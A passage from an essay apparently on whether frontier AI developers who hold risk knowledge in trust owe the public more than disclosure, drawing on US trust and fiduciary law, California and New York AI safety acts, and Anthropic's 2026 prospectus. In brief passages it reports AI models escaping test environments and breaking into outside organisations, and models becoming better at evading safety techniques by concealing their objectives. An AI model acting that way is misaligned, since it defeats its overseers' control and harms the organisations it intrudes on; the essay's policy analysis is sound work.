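# Whether Holding AI Risk Knowledge in Trust Requires Acting on It, Beyond Disclosure

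## What it means to hold AI risk knowledge in trust

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. While building and testing these models, they learn about dangers that the public has no way to discover for itself. This puts them in a position somewhat like that of a trustee, a person or body that holds something for the benefit of others and must use it for them, as when someone manages money for a child. If the comparison holds, it raises the question of whether a developer has done its duty once it tells the truth about a danger, or must also act on what it knows, for instance by keeping a model off the market.

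In law, discharging a duty means doing everything it requires. The question is whether disclosure, meaning telling the people affected or the public the material facts about a risk, discharges a duty of this kind.

### What developers know

Risk knowledge is what a developer has learned about the dangers of its models and methods from tests, incidents and forecasts that outsiders cannot repeat.

The tests measure whether a model can do something gravely harmful. Testers may ask it to work through the steps of making a pathogen, break into a computer network, or evade the software that monitors it. Developers run these tests on unreleased models and on versions with the safeguards switched off, and they keep many of the questions secret because the questions would help someone make a weapon. Some outsiders get access, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic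 Liability* that checking safety claims falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they contract to test the finished product. They also worry that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where no regulator can see them.

Developers also hold knowledge about incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The victim of such a break-in may notice the intrusion, but the developer's logs contain the record of what the model was trying to do and how often it had tried before.

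Forecasts are a harder case. A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use for its next model, what its unreleased models can already do, and how fast results are improving. Its staff can use this information to estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive. Their estimate may be wrong, but outsiders have less information to base one on.

### How developers disclose it now

Developers publish part of this knowledge. The main document is the system card, which some companies call a model card. It is released with a new model and describes the model's uses, the developer's tests and their results. Some companies also write periodic risk reports on the dangers from their models, and incident reports on particular failures. These documents are usually underpinned by a safety framework, the company's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model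 reaches them.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. California and New York have since turned much of that practice into law because, according to legislators' findings in both states, not every developer was giving the public consistent and sufficient information. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) match word for word in many places. Both cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

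Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report, or a system card with the same information, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it explains the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years.

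These acts set a fairly low bar for "catastrophic". A single incident of certain kinds qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Writers on AI safety often use "catastrophic risk" for something much worse, the chance of irreparable harm through mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control.

The two states differ mostly on reporting and penalties. The California penalty in the table comes from Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), and the rest comes from the acts themselves.

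| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of having facts enough to believe so |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents, anonymised | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
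| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In December 2026, only California's rules are binding. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Much of the information collected under the acts never reaches the people at risk. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to a state office, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. Legislators and the governor get a yearly summary that leaves out names. This secrecy may be sensible, since some of the information would help attackers, but a developer can comply fully without the public learning anything about a given incident.

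The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four kinds require death, injury or damage on the catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside this definition, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the OpenAI case did. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the act so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for this kind of conduct. Neither act's list of required contents includes a developer's forecasts about models it has yet to build.

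Illinois has a similar act that takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A new law also requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Congress could still limit such state laws. As of 29 November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

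Legislators in both states treated transparency as only part of safety. Both wrote in their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the duties they enacted mostly concern transparency. The exception is the rule that a large developer must comply with its own framework, which makes a promise to withhold a dangerous model enforceable. But the developer writes that promise itself, and may change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's act also provides that its duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them. If a developer does owe the public something more, filing the documents the act requires will not discharge that duty.

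### Trustees, fiduciaries and what they owe

A beneficiary is a person for whose benefit a trustee holds something and acts. In the AI case, that would be anyone AI could endanger, which is nearly everyone. A fiduciary is anyone, including a trustee, who must use discretionary power over another person's interests for that person's benefit, as a lawyer must for a client.

Four duties matter for what follows. Loyalty forbids a fiduciary to put its own interests ahead of the beneficiary's. Candour requires it to tell the beneficiary what matters to them, welcome or not. Prudence requires a trustee to manage what it holds with the caution and skill of a careful person in its position. The duty of care, which the law also imposes on many people who are not fiduciaries, requires them to find out what matters to the people affected and take reasonable steps on it. Reasonable steps can go beyond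 usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court weighed the price of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo and found a breach.

*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) retells *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an American case about both loyalty and candour. Meinhard and Salmon were partners in a property lease. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a better deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. On Latsonas's account, Salmon owed Meinhard both the news and a share in the deal. But the judge, Benjamin Cardozo, left open whether a timely warning alone would have been enough, since Salmon had given none.

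Knowledge might create duties like these because it can force one party to rely on another. Two strangers doing business can each look out for themselves, unless one knows of a danger that the other cannot discover and also decides how much of it the other will face. The law has often imposed stricter duties on parties who are relied on in this way. Frontier developers appear to be in this position, because they hold the test results and set the release date.

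Whether they fit is in dispute. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* covers a neighbouring problem, the duties that companies owe to users of their AI systems, but its test is useful. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms lacked what fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a real delegation of power by the user, and a vulnerability that arises from trust. He finds these features in AI systems that companies market as advisers or therapists. Even there, he ties the duties to a particular deployment and does not extend them to the company's users in general.

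The general public fits that test poorly. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped start may never have used the model or delegated anything to its developer. A defender of the trustee comparison would answer that such a person depends on the developer more than any user does, because a user can stop using the product. The disagreement is about whether a fiduciary duty requires someone to have entrusted something to the fiduciary, or whether dependence is enough.

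OpenAI says in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty that broad could bind anyone. One can share his doubt about the law and still ask what a developer would morally owe the public if their relationship were roughly that of trustee and beneficiary.

### Who the trustee could be

The company is the obvious candidate. It owns the models and the records, and it can decline to release.

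But a company acts through its directors, who also answer to other people. OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware form in which directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, without having to put either first. Latsonas notes that the Delaware courts have not yet defined that balance. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove the directors and is supposed to have the decisive role in safety and security decisions. If the directors neglected the mission, the state attorney general or shareholders could sue, but the rest of humanity could not. This is a large gap in the comparison with a trust, because the beneficiary of an ordinary private trust can take the trustee to court. New York's RAISE Act leaves the same gap, since it gives private persons no right to sue over violations.

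Individual researchers run the tests and read the logs, so they are often the first to know of a risk. But they seldom have power over a release, and without discretionary power they don't fit the usual idea of a fiduciary. They can still speak up about what they find. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel, though Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

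### The knowledge, or the people who depend on it

Whoever the trustee is, the extent of the duty turns on what exactly the trustee holds.

A developer may hold only the knowledge in trust. An archivist who keeps a town's flood records must keep them accurate, not hide the bad years, and let the townspeople read them, but nobody expects the archivist to build a levee. If a developer is in that position, full and honest disclosure may be all it owes. The hard cases are then about how to disclose, especially when the knowledge would help someone do harm and only the authorities can safely have it.

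The thing held in trust may instead be the safety of the people who depend on the knowledge. An engineer in charge of a dam above a town must report a crack when she finds one, but she also controls the sluices, so reporting the crack without lowering the water would be a poor way to protect the town. On this reading, disclosure is one way to protect people. It is enough if they can use the warning to protect themselves, but if they cannot, whoever holds the knowledge may have to do more.

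Holding AI risk knowledge in trust might require a developer to do four things beyond disclosure. It could withhold a model from public deployment (release to customers), internal deployment (use inside the company), or both. It could slow or pause development, for instance by delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. It could consult the people it would endanger before going ahead. It could also hand the decision to public authorities, whose powers are still changing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government stop a release.

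The view that disclosure is enough opposes all four. On this view, once a developer has told people the truth about a risk, the choice about it passes to customers, voters and legislators, who have a better claim to make it than a company does. A developer that went further would be deciding for them, perhaps to no purpose if a rival released the same thing a month later. California's approach is somewhat similar. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as starting with structured transparency, to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific promise. But that is advice to lawmakers about where to begin. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that a developer with a bad test result owes the public more than disclosure of it.

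## How disclosure can discharge a duty, and when it fails

A warning protects people by changing what somebody does. A weather office cannot stop a storm, but it can warn a coastal town early enough for the residents to leave, and after that it has little left to do. Biscuits containing nuts could kill some shoppers, but a label lets anyone with the allergy buy something else. In both cases, disclosure plausibly discharges the duty.

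Disclosure can be enough for some AI risks. If a developer finds that its model often gets drug doses wrong and prominently warns users, they can check with a pharmacist. Catastrophic risks are harder to address this way, because protection depends on several steps and any of them can fail.

### How a warning protects people

A warning lets people at risk protect themselves only if it reaches them, they understand and believe it, and they have the time and means to avoid or refuse the danger. When they cannot protect themselves, a warning can still help if it prompts someone with power over the source of the danger to act.

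A nut label easily reaches the people it is meant to warn because it is on the package. System cards are long technical documents that few people outside the field read, yet a catastrophe would affect nearly everyone, including small children and people who have never heard of the company. Developers can't warn eight billion people individually, so in practice they tell the press and governments and hope the warning spreads from there.

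It is harder still to get readers to understand and believe a warning. The allergic shopper already knows what nuts do to her, but a developer's warning may concern an event that has never happened, with a probability that the developer can only guess at. Readers also have reasons to doubt the developer. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), people who want faster AI development tend to treat safety talk as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that would lock out competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since, as Mint puts it, AI's enormous risk and enormous potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A company selling AI also has a motive to understate the danger, so a sceptical reader can think the same warning exaggerated or too mild.

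Even if customers believe the disclosure and stop using the model, that doesn't protect them from an epidemic that a single remaining user could start with it.

How much time people have to respond to a disclosure depends partly on when the developer makes it. California's transparency reports are due only on a model's release, so the public may hear of a danger on the day it begins. Smokers had decades to take in the news about cigarettes, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. Mint reports that Anthropic has told investors that AI's role in its own research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

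The remaining audience is the people with power over the source of the risk, and for catastrophic risks disclosure depends mostly on them. A government might order a halt, or a board might overrule its managers. Disclosure fails if nobody has that power, or if those who have it act too late. They may also hear the warning and do nothing. A defender of disclosure would say that this is their decision and the developer has done its part. That seems right if they understood the danger, could have stopped it, and chose on the merits to let it continue, but it is much less convincing if a legislature simply never voted.

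A weather office can discharge its duty by issuing a warning because it cannot control the storm. An AI developer is more like an engineer who controls a dam's sluices, so it needs some other reason to stop at disclosure.

### Knowing a fact and allowing for it

People can understand a warning and still adjust to it too little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied this with advisers' conflicts of interest, for which the usual remedy is disclosure. Volunteers acting as estimators guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggested value from an adviser, another volunteer who could examine the jar closely. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value.

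The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate and others more when the estimator guessed high. In some pairs of the second kind, the estimator learned of the arrangement before guessing. The averages below are rounded.

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, estimator unaware | $20 | $17 |
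| High guess, estimator aware | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, guessing about $6 below it, compared with about $3 below for those who didn't know. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so disclosure left estimators with worse guesses and less money. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after disclosing the conflict, and that some exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

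The same researchers found the pattern again with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Other results are mixed. Ismayilov and Potters found no effect in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). Sah found in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) that disclosure made advisers less biased in settings where the norm is to put clients first. So disclosure doesn't reliably backfire, but when it has no effect, it doesn't protect people either.

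Estimating the coins in a jar is very different from judging a catastrophic risk. The estimators learned about an adviser's motives and had a number to correct. Someone who reads that AI might kill a great many people has no obvious correction to make, and there is little reason to expect her to use the disclosure better than they did, though nobody in these experiments faced such a choice. The advisers' behaviour may be more relevant, because a developer that has published a frank warning could come to feel entitled to go ahead.

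### Facts that are dangerous to publish

Sometimes a developer cannot safely tell everyone what it knows. Suppose testers find that a model can get a novice past one difficult stage in growing a dangerous virus. Publishing that stage and the questions that worked would give readers instructions.

A developer can often publish its conclusion about a risk without the details. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). That is enough to concern a legislator, but it doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Even the conclusion alone may show attackers which model is worth targeting, though most could probably guess.

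In software security, someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program typically tells the maker in private, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Most people accept that users are unknowingly at risk in the meantime, because the maker can fix the flaw. An AI developer can similarly report to a public authority in confidence, as California requires for summaries of internal use. But if the authority has no power to stop the danger, the public remains uninformed and the developer is the only party that both knows of the danger and can act on it. It is then hard to see how the developer's duty could end with the report.

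A company that decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish will be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts too. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but this helps only if someone asks to see it.

### The case that disclosure is enough

The view that a developer owes the public the truth and nothing more can hold even if warnings work badly, because its best arguments are about authority.

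Knowing more about a risk does not give anyone the right to decide about it for other people. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than her patient, but the patient still chooses. If she kept quiet about the operation because she thought he was better off without it, she would be overstepping. On this reasoning, a developer that discovers something alarming must disclose it, but the discovery does not entitle the developer to choose for everyone else.

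The surgeon's case depends on the patient carrying the risk and being able to refuse. When a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the people put at risk had no chance to refuse, so the release is also a decision made for others. If the developer's knowledge doesn't give it the authority to withhold the model, that knowledge doesn't give it the authority to endanger people either. A defender could reply that the two differ because people may normally do what the law allows, and whoever wants to restrict them has to justify it. But a company that declines to sell its own product hardly restricts anyone. The argument has much more force against a developer that tries to stop other people from acting.

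Another argument concerns private power. If a few companies withheld models on their own judgement, they would be deciding, without being elected, how much risk society takes and which benefits it goes without. Their motives might also be mixed. A company could call a model too dangerous for the public while using it internally or selling access to favoured customers. David Sacks, an investor and a leading voice for faster AI development in Donald Trump's circle, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, according to DMNews.

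This worry is serious, and disclosure is part of the answer to it, since outsiders can argue with a developer that publishes its reasons for holding back. But a company that releases a model is also making policy in private, and a temporary hold leaves the public more room to decide than a release does. A legislature that finds a company too cautious can press it to release the model later, but it cannot recall a model once strangers have copied its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. The worry still applies to long holds that nobody outside the company can review.

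The third argument is that an informed public may want the benefits. According to ABC News, Anthropic wrote in its filing that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. People knowingly take risks for far less every time they drive. Someone with an incurable illness might reasonably accept a chance of disaster that a healthy engineer would refuse, and that person could die because of the engineer's caution, which should trouble anyone who favours holding back.

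But people who might agree have not necessarily done so. Sales show what customers want, but a customer cannot accept a risk on her neighbour's behalf. The question of what would count as consent belongs with the duty to consult. The argument also tends to compare having the benefits with never having them, when the usual choice is between having them now and having them after more safety work. The delay may matter enormously to a dying patient, but it matters less to most people, and a catastrophe would take the benefits away as well.

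### Anthropic's prospectus, step by step

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must give prospective buyers before it first sells shares to the public. Risk factors, the things that could hurt an investment, take up 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX's filing had 38 such pages out of more than 250, according to Mint.

Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, but the content of Anthropic's was unusual. The company wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run it without proper safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged this concern exists "within our organization". Anthropic also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that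 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Securities law required Anthropic to warn people who might buy its shares. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Mint, says the purpose is to let people decide whether to put their "hard-earned money" into the deal. The law did not require a warning to anyone else, but anyone could read the filing, and journalists in several countries repeated the phrase about existential risks within days. The prospectus probably reached more people than any system card.

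How well readers understood the warning is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, in a document that few people will read closely. The warning attributes the concern to researchers, regulators and others, and gives no probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has elsewhere given figures as high as 25%. Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while an October essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Amodei as describing the chance that "things go really, really badly". People who call the warning a confession can also misread it, because, as DMNews points out, they skip its conditions.

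An investor who took the warning seriously could decline the shares. That would spare her a loss if a scandal or new regulation brought the price down, and much of the risk section concerns this kind of harm to Anthropic's business. But it would not protect her from extinction. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to DMNews. The share price is weak evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is, because they have little reason to mark down one stock for an event that would wipe out everything else they own.

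If many investors had refused to buy, Anthropic would have had less money for computing power, which might have reduced the danger itself. Instead, they invested about $81 billion. Some savers may become shareholders without choosing to. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned that index funds, which buy whatever shares are on a published list, would have to buy Anthropic's with Americans' retirement savings. According to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026), she noted that the index providers had this year dropped the waiting periods that had kept new companies off the main lists.

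Buying shares to influence the company would not have worked either. Public shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of the votes, because a single share controlled jointly by the seven founders carries the other 50.1%, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

A person who bought no shares could do even less. She could stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, but that would not make her safer, so she depended on someone in power to respond. Several legislators did. Warren sent Amodei ten questions, with answers due by 3 November, and three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies to report, by 11 November, any cases of models escaping control or getting past safeguards. In late October, 杨 (2026) found no public sign that Warren's letter had changed the timetable, according to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, a report for the Chinese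 news site DoNews. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, cleared the sale on 18 November. Trading began the next day, 24 days after the filing became public.

The Common Dreams essay argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and every other frontier developer should have postponed going public until Congress had set up licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability rules and financial backstops. The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. That assumption fails in a catastrophe, because nobody can pay for the harm afterwards, so controls have to come first. The essay adds that, under current law, the SEC can delay a share sale but cannot block one on the grounds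 that the business is dangerous.

The writer also argues that once tens of millions of households own the shares through pension and index funds, many investors will have a reason to fight any slowdown. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it non-cancellable, which would make a pause expensive. If the writer is right, the sale made it harder for anyone with power to respond to the danger Anthropic was disclosing. The added resistance from investors is a prediction, and shareholders might instead press for caution if accidents threatened their savings. However, they would have trouble getting it with a minority of the votes.

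Mint reports that Anthropic presented the sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Anthropic also says in the filing that without enough computing power, it may be unable to train models that can compete. The reasoning seems to be that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, and that staying there takes more money than private investors will readily supply.

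This explains Anthropic's desire for the money better than it explains the timing. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Infobae, so the delay of a few months that the essay proposed would probably not have crippled it. But its commitments are far larger, and Mowshowitz puts those for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could also argue that waiting while less careful rivals went ahead would only help them. That argument matters even more for proposals to slow development itself.

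Amodei treated the warning as only part of what his company owed. According to DMNews, he said when he rang the opening bell on 19 November that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (independent experts with employee-like access who check a company's safety practice) but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Public shareholders cannot hold Amodei to his pledge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of the board, comes closer to being able to, though Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

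## What trust law requires a trustee to do with what it knows

Amodei offered to do more than disclose, but nobody who bought shares that day could have required him to. By contrast, a trustee who learns of a threat to what she holds for other people must deal with it, and telling them is only part of that duty.

Suppose a trustee manages a small block of flats for two sisters who live there, and a plumber tells her that the boiler room smells of gas. She must have it inspected and use the findings to decide, as carefully as a sensible landlord would, whether the boiler is safe to run. If it isn't, she must repair it or turn it off, and later check that the repair has held. She must also tell the sisters, but if she told them promptly and accurately and left the unsafe boiler running, she would still be in breach of trust.

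### Prudence and informing

The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the main reference for American trust law, is a summary by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but don't have to. It treats the duties of prudence and informing in separate sections. Prudence means managing the trust with reasonable care, skill and caution, and a trustee with special skills must use them. If that applied to AI, a company that advertised the best safety researchers in the industry would have to use that expertise. Informing means keeping beneficiaries reasonably up to date on important developments, especially facts they need to protect themselves. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) likewise lists a trustee's duty to account to beneficiaries separately from the rule on prudent investing, which dates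 to an 1830 case.

Informing beneficiaries mostly helps them supervise a trustee who still has to do the work. The sisters probably have no right to order the repair themselves, because the trustee controls the building, but they can use the trustee's letter to complain, and to take her to court if she does nothing. A developer's disclosures similarly let outsiders judge it, but a warning does less for the public than the letter does for the sisters, because the public can't sue.

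### Monitoring, and offering a choice

A dispute over pension fees produced one of the clearest rulings on what a trustee must do after choosing an investment. ERISA, the US statute on workplace retirement plans, makes the people who run those plans fiduciaries, and courts use trust law to determine their duties. In 2007, several members of Edison International's plan sued over six mutual funds, three added in 1999 and three in 2002. The plan was paying the price charged to small investors, although with billions of dollars to invest it could have bought practically identical funds for less. Claims expire after six years, and the lower courts held that the complaint about the 1999 funds came too late because circumstances had not changed enough since then to require a new review.

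The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015). A trustee has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose them carefully at the start. Failing to do so in the six years before a lawsuit could be a new breach, however old the original choice was. The opinion quotes the Restatement, under which a trustee's duties apply to "monitoring and reviewing investments" as well as making them. By then Edison's lawyers accepted that the duty existed. The justices did not decide how thorough the review had to be, or whether the plan's managers had fallen short.

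A developer with a trustee's duties would have to keep checking whether a model is safe after releasing it, and withdraw it if it no longer is. A model that looked safe in March may look unsafe in September, once users have found ways around its safeguards or connected it to new tools. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one whose weights it has published, so a prudent trustee would want to be much surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights.

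The second pension case bears more directly on the idea that disclosure passes responsibility to the people making the choices. Northwestern University's staff build their own retirement portfolios from a menu of investments that the plan's administrators select. Some staff complained that the menu included needlessly expensive funds and confusing options, and that the plan paid too much for record-keeping. An appeals court dismissed the case because the cheap funds they wanted were also on the menu.

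In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court and held 8–0 that employees' freedom to choose their investments did not excuse the retirement plan's administrators for offering bad ones. The administrators had to evaluate each option independently, and they would breach their duty if they failed to remove an imprudent one within a reasonable time.

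A defender of disclosure can fairly say that *Hughes* settled little. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the complaint was plausible enough to proceed, and they stressed that the answer would depend on the circumstances. The administrators were also fiduciaries by statute, and no statute makes AI developers fiduciaries. But if we accept the trustee comparison for the sake of argument, it is hard to maintain that offering people an informed choice is enough. The public is also in a worse position with AI than the Northwestern staff were, because each of them could avoid an overpriced fund and nobody can opt out of an epidemic.

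### Conflicts that disclosure cannot cure

Investment advisers are fiduciaries too, and the rules that govern them rely heavily on disclosure. An adviser who earns a commission for recommending a particular fund can often keep it if the client knows and agrees. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. With that consent, the conflict itself no longer breaches the adviser's duty. However, the SEC adds that the adviser must still serve the client's best interest, and that disclosure and consent alone don't accomplish this.

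The same division applies to risk. Advisers must describe the material risks of their strategies in a brochure, and they must also consider those risks when deciding which clients to advise to invest. For example, they must ask whether a client is able and willing to bear the risk, and whether the potential benefits may justify it. A developer that followed this practice would publish its findings in the system card and also use them to ask whether the people exposed to the risk could bear it.

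Some conflicts of interest are too complex for disclosure to work, because the adviser's explanation may be too vague to show the client how the conflict could affect the advice, or too detailed for an ordinary client to follow. The SEC says the adviser should then eliminate the conflict, or reduce it until the client can understand a disclosure of it. Some in the industry doubted that these conflicts exist, and the fund manager Allianz wrote that it had never come across one. The SEC reworded the passage in response but kept its guidance on handling such conflicts.

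The SEC also does not let an adviser who already has a conflict say that it "may" have one. Developers often describe AI's dangers conditionally, which is fair for a catastrophe that nobody can predict but would mislead people about something the developer had already seen in its tests. Anthropic's prospectus hedges about extinction but says outright that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques.

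In other ways the interpretation leans toward disclosure. An adviser and client can agree on how much the adviser will do, and an adviser paid once for a single financial plan probably doesn't have to monitor anything afterwards. The adviser doesn't have to check that each client understood a disclosure, and clients can consent just by remaining clients. On that model, someone who keeps using a chatbot after a clear warning might reasonably count as having accepted the risk to herself. But the SEC doesn't let an adviser infer consent when the adviser knows, or should know, that the client didn't understand. And people who have never used the chatbot can't consent this way, because they have no relationship with its developer to continue.

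### When consent releases a trustee

Consent can release a fiduciary from liability for a particular act, but not from the duty as a whole. The SEC quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a companion volume on people who act for others, on when consent is valid. The fiduciary must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the other person's judgement. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of transaction expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A broad advance release is unlikely to be valid, because the person signing it can't foresee how the fiduciary might exploit it. The SEC treats a general waiver as invalid even when the client is sophisticated.

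Many AI products come with terms of service that resemble such a release. Marks argues that companies should not be able to use this boilerplate to disclaim fiduciary duties. Benthall and Shekman add the practical objection that most people don't read the contracts they click through, and that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to show them whatever gets their uninformed consent.

In a trust, a beneficiary's consent also counts only if she is capable of giving it, and one adult's consent does not normally bind the other beneficiaries. If the older sister agrees to leave the boiler running through the winter, the trustee still has to answer to the younger one. Likewise, a person who reads every warning about AI and accepts the risk can excuse a developer only for the danger to herself, and small children can't excuse the developer at all.

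A trustee can still act when beneficiaries disagree. Her duty of impartiality, Benthall and Shekman explain, allows her to treat beneficiaries unequally as long as neither favouritism nor her own interests influence the balance. A developer in her position could weigh a dying patient's wish for a model that might speed up drug research against the wish of the patient's neighbours to wait, but it could not count its own revenue as a reason to side with the patient.

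### Lange's account of care and conflict

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary duties to the companies behind AI assistants. He focuses on people who return to an assistant over weeks or months for advice, tutoring, work or companionship. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and its users come to rely on it over time but can't check what the developer is doing or adequately protect themselves. In his view, the developer becomes a fiduciary because, by designing an assistant that appears to act for the user, it has in effect promised to do so, even if its contract says otherwise. He doesn't think control over someone's important interests is enough to create the duty, since employers have that control over employees without being their fiduciaries.

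Lange derives four duties from this: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care requires a developer to find out when its users need it to act, and then to respond appropriately. His example is a user prone to delusions whose beliefs an agreeable assistant reinforces over several weeks. Each reply may look harmless to the user, but the developer can see the pattern across many conversations. If it could have detected the pattern and didn't look, it has breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. It must also decide in advance what it will do when its monitoring finds something, and who will be responsible.

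The duty to look has limits, since monitoring costs money and intrudes on privacy. Lange wants people with no commercial ties to the developer to review its claims about cost, rather than letting the developer decide what is reasonable. These reviewers would have access to the developer's data and the authority to publish what they find. A developer may limit monitoring to protect its users' privacy, but it may not use privacy to justify designing a system that keeps it from learning something it has a duty to know.

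The rule on conflicts belongs to loyalty. A developer that earns more when people spend longer with its assistant has an interest that can pull against theirs. Lange follows fiduciary law in setting an order for dealing with this:

1. If the developer can eliminate the conflict, it must.
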